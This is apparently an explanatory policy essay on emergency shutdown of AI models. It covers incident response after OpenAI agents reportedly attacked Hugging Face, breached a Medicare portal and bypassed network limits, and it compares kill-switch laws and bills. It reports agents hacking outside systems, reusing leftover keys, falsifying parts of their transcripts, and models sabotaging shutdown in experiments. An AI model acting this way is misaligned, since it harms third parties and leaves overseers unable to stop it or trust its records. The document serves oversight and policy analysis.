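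It is unclear whether a shutdown ended the attack. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, sent researchers to OpenAI to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on July 12, but they could not say why so many had ended then.

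The monitors that read agents' reasoning were not running during these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) claims that the company's current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI had by then improved the monitors using what it learned from this attack. They might do less well against an attack that nobody has studied.

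Detection took much longer in Australia. On June 18 (June 19 in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance programme. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after a review of billions of past runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why the government's systems had also missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

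In the third incident, in September, monitoring worked better and the delay came afterwards.

| Incident | When the agents acted | When OpenAI recognised the problem | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | Seven days after the attack ended |
| Medicare portal | June 18 | By August 12 | Up to eight weeks |
| Network restriction during training | September 20 | When a reviewer acknowledged an alert | About two and a half hours from then until staff stopped the run |

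### Deciding to stop

Whoever receives an alert has to act on incomplete evidence. If pausing a test for a day costs $50,000 in idle computers and delayed work, and missing a real attack costs $10 million, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real attack is above 0.5%. The $50,000 is invented, but experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI had probably spent $4 million to $15 million on computing alone to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

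A company that followed this rule might have to accept as many as 199 needless pauses for every attack it stopped. Engineers who wait for strong evidence before interrupting a colleague's work will wait too long. But the result depends on how much the pause costs. If a day without a public service cost $50 million, a $10 million attack would not justify shutting the service down for a day even if the attack were certain, so staff need narrower options than a full shutdown.

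After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI changed its procedure so that staff who receive its most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the test had kept running because staff were unsure. The extra monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

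On September 20, less than a month after OpenAI published the 30-minute rule, an agent in a training run bypassed a restriction on its internet access. OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and staff were confused about whether to stop it. They stopped it manually about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. That is about five times the limit, although it is unclear whether OpenAI had classed the alert as severe enough for the rule to apply.

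TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) says in its headline that OpenAI's "kill switch failed". More precisely, the automatic stop failed and the manual one worked late. The two are connected, because people who expect an automatic system to stop a dangerous run may assume that a run is safe if it hasn't been stopped.

OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically if the staff on call do not answer an alert, and it eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems. This would save hours, but a false alarm could halt valuable work before anyone checked whether the problem was real. An outsider who learned what triggers the shutdown could also set it off deliberately.

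### Choosing how much to stop

A developer can stop as little as one agent's access to a single tool or as much as an entire data centre. A narrow stop does less damage to legitimate work but leaves more ways for the harm to continue.

| What staff stop | What may keep running | Main side effects |
|---|---|---|
| One agent's permissions | The agent, which may find another route | Its task fails |
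| One customer's access | The model, for everyone else, including the same person under a new name | The customer's legitimate work stops, and staff may have blamed the wrong customer |
| A model's public service | Copies inside the company | Every person and business that depends on the model loses it at once |
| Internal use | Any public service | Research stops, including safety research |
| A training run | Saved copies of the partly trained model | Expensive chips sit idle, and work since the last saved copy may be lost |
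| A data centre | Copies in other data centres | Unrelated services stop, and investigators may lose evidence |

OpenAI tried a narrow stop first. On July 5 it took the affected system offline and revoked the agents' credentials, then closed the weaknesses it knew about. By July 8 the agents had found another weakness and were back on the internet. On July 20 OpenAI went much further, removing 22 administrator accounts that models had created, blocking the hacking test throughout the company, and at first cutting off outgoing network access for all work in that research environment.

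To shut off only some users or copies of a model, a developer must also be able to tell them from the rest. Anthropic could not do this in June when it received the order to cut off foreign nationals, so it had to withdraw two models worldwide.

Shutting down ChatGPT would not have stopped any of the three incidents, because all of them involved agents working inside OpenAI. The company never intended to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Developers often test new models with fewer safeguards than customers' versions have, so a shutdown plan that covers only products would miss some of a developer's most dangerous systems.

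The side effects can also weaken safety. Fortune reports that OpenAI is making more use of AI models to monitor other models during training and testing. If those monitors ran on the model or in the data centre that staff had shut down, the company would lose its monitoring of models still running elsewhere. The monitors should run separately, and someone should check that they still work after each part of the company's systems goes offline.

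Cutting power to a data centre stops only the copies of the model running in that building. A developer that rents its computers also needs the owner's cooperation, and the shutdown could disrupt the owner's other customers in the building, such as a hospital that runs its records system there.

The means of stopping a model should be out of the model's reach. In laboratory experiments, some models have sabotaged a shutdown procedure to finish a task, occasionally even after being explicitly told to allow the shutdown. A model's access matters whatever the reason for its behaviour. On July 19 agents gained administrator rights over a group of computers at OpenAI, and an administrator can typically start new programs and change who is allowed to stop them. Staff could not have been sure that commands sent through those computers would work.

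### Confirming that everything has stopped

A developer needs a complete list of where its models are running. OpenAI's list seems to have been incomplete. By July 23, staff had reported shutting down all work that used the family of models behind the attack. On July 29, nine days after identifying its agents as the attackers, OpenAI found and shut down another version from the same family, which had been handling only a little traffic.

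An agent can leave accounts, keys and files behind after its run ends, so staff have to search for these as well as for running programs. The agents that gained administrator access on July 19 ran on a different model from those that had carried out most of the attack. They found access keys that the earlier agents had left in storage and used them to regain control of a system. OpenAI chose to rebuild the affected computers from scratch.

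The records investigators use may also be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues evaluated agents' transcripts and found that the agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of them. Staff should compare an agent's transcript with records the agent cannot edit, such as network logs kept on a separate system.

Outsiders have confirmed much less about OpenAI's response than about its agents' behaviour. The METR investigators worked at the company for six days in total and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, largely using AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their work did not cover OpenAI's own investigation and repairs. CrowdStrike, a security company hired by OpenAI, helped check OpenAI's key findings, but the dates on which OpenAI stopped each model come mainly from OpenAI itself.

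### Restarting

A restart can undo a successful shutdown. When OpenAI resumed testing on July 7, it had fixed the weakness it knew about but didn't understand what the agents had been doing together. The attack on Hugging Face began four days later. Whoever approves a restart should ask why the model caused harm as well as how it got past the safeguards.

Answering that can take weeks. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. The researchers might also retrain a model without some of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. Meanwhile the developer is paying for idle computers and its rivals are still working, so it will be tempted to restart once it has fixed the most obvious fault.

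Restarting in stages makes a shutdown less disruptive and the restart less dangerous. After the July attack, OpenAI decided separately for each kind of work whether it could resume and with what limits on network access. After the September incident, it decided to keep its wider pause in place until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and testers had attacked the system again. It also decided never to resume training the model involved.

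Even a harmless system can fail when it is restarted. OpenAI describes an outage that began after a safety mechanism paused part of the software that assigns computers to its models. During the pause, other software kept queuing changes based on increasingly outdated information. When the pause ended, all the changes took effect at once and took many of the models' computers out of service, disrupting several models for about 30 minutes. Far more work could build up during a long shutdown of a popular service, so engineers would need to clear out old instructions and let users back gradually.

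### What no developer can recall

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers publish their weights. If a developer later discovers a danger, it can take down the download page and warn people, but it cannot switch off copies that people have already downloaded. It cannot switch off a stolen copy either, and it may not know that the copy exists. The only reliable precautions are to test a model before publishing its weights and to guard the weights of models kept private.

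*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) uses the term "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional means of halting dangerous AI work worldwide, including ways for governments to monitor computing power. This is much broader than one company's shutdown procedure. Barnett and Scher want it because they think the present course will probably end in human extinction. Readers who find that far too pessimistic can still accept their narrower point that a company's own switch leaves other developers' models running. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to match the abilities of its attacking agents soon.

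A shutdown also cannot reverse what an agent has already done on other people's systems. At Hugging Face, agents downloaded four private collections of code and copied some private test data into a public dataset. Stopping the agents did not make that data private again. A program that an agent has started on someone else's server can keep running after the model stops, because the program no longer needs the model.

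The owners of those systems have to repair the damage, so they need to know about it quickly. OpenAI told Hugging Face about stolen credentials on July 20, the day it found them, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. But OpenAI did not notify the Australian government until September 10, about four weeks after recording the Medicare incident and twelve weeks after the agent opened the files. It emailed an address meant for security tips from the public. According to Information Age, staff saw the message almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email was sent.

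OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or kept a way back in. If it had, that access could have remained open all summer. OpenAI's Jason Kwon apologised at an Australian parliamentary hearing in October and said the company had learned that it was "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He said OpenAI would now notify those affected immediately and was reviewing its agents' tests as far back as November 2025.

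### Drills, fallback services and a named decision-maker

The trading firm Knight Capital had full control of its computers on August 1, 2012, when faulty software began sending millions of unintended orders to the stock market. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission later found that Knight lacked adequate procedures to guide its staff in such an emergency. While attempting a repair, employees removed new software from the servers where it was working correctly, which made the problem worse.

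A drill can reveal this kind of confusion before a real emergency. An AI company could have a harmless test agent break a rule at night, without warning the staff on call. It would measure how long they took to notice the violation, decide what to do and stop the agent, and count any copies they missed. OpenAI plans regular automated tests of whether its monitoring detects problems, but such tests leave out the person who has to decide what an alert means. A drill on September 19 might have shown that the automatic stop did not work and that staff did not know what to do without it.

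Drills on a public service are harder because customers will notice. A developer could begin with its internal models, then warn customers and withdraw an older public model for ten minutes. The withdrawal would also show which customers have no backup.

If a shutdown would cut off hospitals or payment systems, managers will hesitate to order one. Fallback services make the decision easier. A business might keep an older model ready, hold an account with another developer or train its employees to do the most urgent work by hand. When ChatGPT's logins failed on August 20, the outage also appeared to affect the APIs that connect other companies' software to OpenAI's models, according to Cyber Daily's *OpenAI outage impacts logins, ChatGPT and APIs* (2026). A second model from the same developer may therefore be a poor fallback.

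Switching to a rival's model is safer for one customer, but rivals may not have enough capacity for all of them. If the developer that shuts down handles 40 of every 100 requests to AI models and the others have room for only 15 more, 25 cannot be served. Developers would need to agree in advance which customers get priority, so that a hospital does not have to compete for capacity with a company writing advertisements.

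An emergency shutdown mechanism doesn't help if nobody knows who may order its use. The incidents in June and September both suggest that a company should name a person, with a deputy, for every hour of the day, and give that person both the authority to order a shutdown and the technical access to carry it out. The company should also promise not to punish anyone for a reasonable false alarm. Without that promise, an employee who can see the disruption a pause would cause but not the harm it might prevent will usually let the model run.

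Many people should be able to order a stop, because a delay may be dangerous and they can usually reverse a mistaken pause. Fewer should be able to approve a restart. OpenAI is writing clearer rules on stopping and restarting.

A board committee or a group of trustees can rarely meet within 30 minutes, so guardians are badly suited to ordering an emergency stop. They can approve the rules in advance, insist on drills, and control the restart, when there is more time to think and investors have the most to gain from haste. Before testing resumed on July 7, a committee with that power could have asked why agents had taken over one of OpenAI's own systems.

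## Whether law should require a shutdown capability, and who should control it

A developer that can stop its model within minutes may still decide to leave it running. The developer would lose sales during a shutdown, while other people bear much of the harm that the shutdown would prevent.

### Why a company may stop too late

Suppose stopping a model causes a loss of C. If the model keeps running, there is a chance p that it will do harm of size L, which stopping it would have prevented. The expected harm is p × L, so a shutdown is worthwhile when p is greater than C/L.

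In September 2026, Axios cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion, which the company had not confirmed. A company with that revenue takes in about $2.7 billion every two weeks. Suppose it could avert a possible $50 billion disaster by withdrawing its models for two weeks, and its users would lose as much as the company did. The shutdown would cost $5.4 billion in total, so the public would gain from it if the chance of disaster were above about 11%.

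But suppose the company would have to pay for only a fifth of the harm, or $10 billion, because many victims could not prove their losses in court. It would then stop only if the chance of harm were above about 27% ($2.7 billion divided by $10 billion). At a 20% chance, it would keep the models running even though the public would be better off if it stopped.

Everything here except the revenue is invented, and other figures can reverse the result.

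| Assumption changed | Public's threshold | Company's threshold | The company stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 27% | Too late |
| The company pays for all of the harm | 11% | 5% | Too early |
| Users lose ten times as much as the company | 59% | 27% | Too early |
| The harm is $10 billion | 54% | Above 100% | Never |
| The shutdown lasts one day | 0.8% | 1.9% | Too late |

The company stops too late whenever it bears a smaller share of the harm than of the losses from stopping. With the original figures, it bears a fifth of the harm and half of the losses. If hospitals and banks depended on its models so heavily that users lost ten times as much from a shutdown as the company did, it would bear only an eleventh of the losses, less than its share of the harm, and would stop too readily.

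Lost revenue is also a rough measure of what a shutdown costs. The company would save some computing expenses, but customers who switched to a rival might never return.

Legally requiring a company to be able to stop a model doesn't change these incentives, but it can narrow the range of risks over which the company and the public disagree. Suppose the company could disable only the dangerous ability, with a tenth of the loss to itself and its users. The public's threshold would fall from 11% to 1.1% and the company's from 27% to 2.7%, so they would disagree only if the chance of disaster was between 1.1% and 2.7%. The law should therefore require companies to have narrow ways of stopping a model as well as a way to shut it down completely.

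### What laws and bills require

#### California's two attempts

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, contained a broad shutdown requirement. Before training a model that would cost more than $100 million and use more than 10^26 computing operations, a developer had to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model and every copy or modified version under the developer's control. The developer also had to describe when it would carry out a full shutdown and, when doing so, consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

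SB 1047 would have required companies that ran large computing clusters to have their own means of cutting off a customer's models. No official could have ordered a shutdown under the bill, and the state attorney general could only have asked a court for an injunction. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful AI Models?* nevertheless describes it as an attempt at a "government-accessible" kill switch.

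Governor Newsom vetoed the bill without mentioning the shutdown duty. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, which might give the public a false sense of security, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. The veto is therefore poor evidence that California considered a shutdown duty and rejected it.

SB 53, the law that California did adopt, imposes no such duty. When it was a bill, a committee proposed that developers disclose whether they could shut down a model during a critical incident. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) stressed that this would not require them to have that ability. The final text seems to omit even the disclosure requirement. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) lists the topics that a developer's published framework must cover, which include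 responding to critical safety incidents but not shutdown. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, developers must report such incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat.

#### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) combines a duty to maintain shutdown capabilities with a power to give orders. It covers companies that operate a system developed with more than $100 million of computing, offer it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Within 90 days of enactment, the Department of Homeland Security would have to write rules requiring these companies to be able to stop a model from answering requests, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down.

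The department could order proportionate action once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. A system's unintended conduct would qualify if it killed ten people or did $100 million of damage. An incident would also qualify if a system hid an ability from its monitors, interfered with a shutdown or pursued a goal that its developer and operator did not intend. That last criterion could cover many ordinary failures of AI agents, so officials would have wide discretion.

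The definition also has a large gap. As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, an incident must occur outside "structured testing", but the attack on Hugging Face that prompted the bill began inside a test. The department could argue that the agents had left the test by the time they reached another company's servers, and OpenAI could argue that they were still in it. Congress could settle this by exempting only conduct that stays inside the test environment. The definition should also mention training explicitly, as SB 1047 did.

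A company that defied an emergency order would face a fine of up to $20 million a day. A company with revenue of $70 billion a year would take in about $190 million a day, so it could keep its model running and pay the maximum fine with about a tenth of its revenue. The department could also refer the case to the US attorney general, who could ask a court to intervene, and the risk of a court order would probably matter more to such a company than the fine.

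The bill was still in a House committee in late November 2026. Lieu, who becomes chair of the House Democrats in January, wanted it passed before the session ended. In September, Republican Senator John Kennedy asked for unanimous consent to advance his AI Emergency Button Act. The attempt failed, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). A single senator can block such a request, so the failure shows little about how a full vote would go.

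Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects the new Democratic majorities to press for AI safety laws and sees some Republican interest, but says their scope and timing are uncertain under a divided government. President Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

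#### The power that Washington has already used

In June 2026, without a shutdown law, the Commerce Department issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the department probably relied on its power to impose an export licence requirement on a single company by letter, without public consultation. It had used such letters to restrict sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

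Rozenshtein finds this legal basis plausible but not secure. Export controls fit a model's weights fairly well, because a company could send the weights abroad. When someone uses a model over the internet, the weights stay on the company's servers, and it is far from clear that this use counts as an export. In January 2026 the House had passed a separate bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

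No court settled the question. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) reports that Anthropic chose to cooperate instead of suing. The government let a limited set of vetted users back onto Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30.

#### Europe, Britain, China and the Seoul commitments

The EU's AI Act requires a shutdown capability mainly for certain uses of AI, not for frontier models as such. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run a power grid, must design them so that a human overseer can safely halt them with a "stop" button or similar procedure. An employer could stop a recruitment tool this way, but the underlying model would remain available to everyone else.

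For general-purpose models, the Act gives the European Commission power over access to the market. If an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $70 billion, the maximum would be $2.1 billion, equal to 105 days of the top daily fine in the AI Kill Switch Act. But a model withdrawn from the European market could still be used elsewhere, or inside the company that made it.

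Britain appears to have no law that requires AI developers to maintain an emergency shutdown mechanism. A cybersecurity bill introduced in November 2025 proposed letting ministers give directions to operators of essential services, including large data centres, when national security was at risk. Ministers might be able to use this power against a dangerous model, although the bill was mainly about attacks on the operators.

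China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to stop producing unlawful content when they discover it, and let regulators order them to suspend service for serious violations. The rules mostly concern what the public can read and see. They exclude models that a company does not offer to the public, so they would not cover a dangerous agent in an internal test.

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. The companies promised restraint, not a technical means of stopping a model, although some newspapers called the agreement a kill switch. The commitments are also voluntary. Anthropic, one of the signatories, dropped its own commitment to pause less than two years later.

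| Text | Who must be able to stop a model | Who else can order or compel a stop | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Developers and operators of computing clusters | A court, if the state attorney general sues | None, vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53 | Nobody | Nobody | In force |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Large commercial operators | Homeland Security | None, still a bill |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The person overseeing each system | Market regulators | Binding law |
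| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Nobody expressly | The Commission, within the EU market | Binding law |
| Seoul commitments | Nobody | Nobody | Voluntary |

### What stock trading can teach

European law has required an emergency stop for algorithmic trading since January 2018. An investment firm that trades by algorithm must be able to cancel immediately any or all of its orders that have not yet gone through, an ability the rules call "kill functionality". Exchanges must have it too, partly so that they can cancel a firm's orders if the firm cannot. The firm's compliance staff must either have direct access to the switch or be able at all times to reach someone who does.

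Knight Capital's loss of more than $460 million in 2012 shows why regulators wanted such rules. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, its software made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that referred to the error, but the emails were not designed as alerts and staff did not act on them. US rules already required brokers to have controls against erroneous orders, and the Securities and Exchange Commission later fined Knight $12 million because its controls were inadequate.

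Knight bore most of the loss itself, so it had a strong incentive to stop quickly. It failed to do so because its staff did not understand what was happening. A duty to prepare can therefore help even a company whose interests match the public's. But the case offers little evidence about a company that understands the danger and prefers to continue because others will bear most of the harm.

The comparison fails in other ways too. An exchange can see every order and who placed it, but nobody outside an AI company can see everything its models do. Cancelling an unfilled order usually does little harm to other people, but withdrawing a model can interrupt work at thousands of businesses. And in experiments, some AI agents have looked for ways around a shutdown, which trading software does not do.

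Cancelling Knight's remaining orders would not have reversed its completed trades, so traders also limit in advance how much a program may buy or sell. An AI developer could similarly restrict which outside systems an agent can reach. If a law required only a shutdown capability, companies might neglect such limits. This would be an example of the false baseline of safety that Adam Thierer warns about.

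Legislators could still copy two features of the trading rules in an AI law. The rules require a firm to have the switch without listing every occasion for using it, and they give a second organisation a way to stop the firm's orders if the firm's own controls fail.

### Who should hold the authority

The person who can shut down a model fastest is rarely the one who cares most about the public. The table compares four candidates for the authority to order a shutdown.

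| Who decides | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The company's managers | They know the system and can act within minutes | They bear the lost sales but only part of the harm |
| An independent officer inside the company | Access to the same information, with no shares to protect | Managers can withhold information or support |
| The computing provider | It can cut off a model when the developer cannot | It cannot easily tell what the model is doing, and it may be a competitor |
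| A regulator | It can consider harm to everyone | It learns of problems late and may face political pressure |

The company's own staff have to make the first decision in a fast emergency, because no one else will know enough in time. A law could improve that decision by requiring an officer with a fixed salary, no shares and the authority to stop any model without asking the chief executive. The way the trading rules treat compliance staff is a modest precedent. The law could also protect the officer from retaliation by requiring a regulator to approve any dismissal.

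Such an officer might be too cautious, because they would lose no pay for preventing an unsafe launch and earn no reward for keeping a useful service running. In the example, an officer who ignored the costs to both users and the company would stop the models at a chance of disaster far below 11%. To limit the effects of excessive caution, the officer's order could expire after, say, 72 hours unless the board or its guardians confirmed it.

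Computing providers are a useful backup for shutting down a model, but they are poorly placed to decide when to do it. Anthropic rents computers from Google and SpaceX, which both own rival AI developers. If the law let providers decide when a customer's model was too dangerous, they could use that power against a competitor. SB 1047 avoided this problem by requiring providers to be able to shut down a customer's model without saying that they should decide when. A clearer law would have them act only on the developer's instruction or a lawful order. A developer that owns its data centres, as Google does, has no outside provider as a backup, so an inspector would have to check that its own shutdown mechanism worked.

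A regulator will usually be too slow to order the first shutdown. The AI Kill Switch Act would give a company 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, but the attack on Hugging Face lasted three days. Thierer told Reason it was "very unlikely" that the government could use the bill immediately against such intrusions. Shortening the deadline to 24 hours would help, but the department could still learn of an attack a day late and would then need time to understand it.

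The regulator's power is more useful when a company knows of a danger and refuses to stop, or wants to restart before it has found the cause. Those disputes last days or weeks, which leaves time to gather evidence. They are also the cases where the company's 27% threshold and the public's 11% threshold would lead to different decisions.

### Objections to a mandate

#### Needless shutdowns

The June order may have been a false alarm. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could produce a working cyberweapon. He also said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that a tester had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. The government never published the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic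 “Export Controls Directive”*, so outsiders could not tell which account was right.

R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that every model, like any other software, has flaws that need patching, and asks whether the government may now shut down a model whenever somebody finds a flaw. The think tank CEPA argues that the order also harmed safety, the opposite of its purpose, by hurting people who used the models to defend computer systems.

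These are good arguments against a power that can only stop everything. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) blames the 18-day outage on the lack of proportionate remedies and a trusted way to evaluate models. An official with better options might have required Anthropic to block the disputed technique while an independent laboratory tested it. The AI Kill Switch Act does allow milder steps, including disabling one ability or moving users to an earlier version, but it sets no expiry date for an order and requires no independent test.

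It also provides no compensation. Officials would be blamed for a disaster, but their department would pay nothing for a needless shutdown, so they have a reason to order one at almost any level of risk. If the department had to compensate the company, and perhaps its users, for an order the evidence did not justify, it would have to take their losses into account.

Compensation could also encourage honesty. The US Department of Agriculture pays farmers for poultry it orders destroyed during bird flu outbreaks, partly so that they report sick birds early. An AI company might likewise report a problem sooner if it expected to be compensated for any resulting loss.

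Needless orders are hard to identify because a successful shutdown leaves no disaster to point to, so even a justified order may look like a mistake. A court should therefore ask whether the evidence supported the order when the official gave it, and ignore whether harm followed. It should also deny payment to a company whose carelessness created the danger. Even so, a bill of several billion dollars might deter an official from giving a justified order, so legislators would probably need to cap the payment or take it from a separate fund.

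#### Political abuse

A government could use a shutdown power to punish a company it dislikes or help one it favours. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court when the June order arrived, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. This doesn't prove that officials acted in bad faith, but because the government published no standard or reasons, the public had no good way to rule it out.

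Dario Amodei had called for a government power of this kind only days earlier. He wanted officials to be able to block a model that an outside assessment had found unacceptably risky, with safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, adds that Amodei proposed compulsory outside testing for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

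Court review, the usual reply to this concern, might come too late to protect a company. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and would have to obey in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., but a ruling might take months, and even if the company won, it could already have lost many of its customers.

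A stronger safeguard would make the order lapse after a few days unless a judge confirmed it. The judge could see secret evidence in private, and the department would know it soon had to defend its reasons. The review would not delay a shutdown in a real emergency, because the model would stay off until the hearing.

Congress would also have to limit existing powers. The AI Kill Switch Act amends only the Homeland Security Act, so the Commerce Department could still send another export letter without a covered incident or a deadline, and officials who wanted to avoid the new safeguards would use that older power instead.

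#### Attacks on the switch

Someone who gained control of a shutdown mechanism could turn off a service that hospitals, banks and security teams rely on. A model with access to the mechanism might disable it. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) states the most extreme form of the objection in its title.

The danger is real, but a mandate would add less to it than the title suggests. Developers already need some way to withdraw a faulty model, and a criminal who took over their administrators' accounts could use it today. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, each company's own staff would carry out orders, so the bill would not create a single remote control for every company's models.

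That leaves the risk of forged orders and of dishonest or careless staff. Companies could confirm each order through a second channel and keep the controls on a separate network. They could let any duty engineer stop an internal test but require two people to withdraw a public service. Needing a second person would add a few minutes, a reasonable delay when a mistake could cut off millions of users. A regulator should test these arrangements, because a law that required a switch but not security for it could make the public less safe.

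#### Open models

If the law required developers to be able to stop every copy of a model, including downloaded copies, no covered developer could lawfully publish a model's weights. Researchers and small companies would lose models they can study and adapt, and customers would depend more on a few large suppliers.

SB 1047 limited the shutdown requirement to copies of a model under the developer's control. The AI Kill Switch Act has no such limit. It would require a covered company to be able to shut down its "covered technology", and the department would only have to consider how developers make weights available when it updates the definitions. One administration could therefore exempt published models, and the next could effectively ban large companies from publishing them. Legislators should decide for themselves whether the requirement covers published models.

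The narrower duty creates a loophole, since a company could escape part of it by publishing a model that it would otherwise have to be able to shut down. Requiring companies to test models before publishing them would partly close this loophole. The law could also apply to cloud companies that run published models for paying customers, because they can stop the copies on their own servers even though the original developer cannot. The AI Kill Switch Act already seems broad enough to cover cloud companies that earn $500 million a year from such a model.
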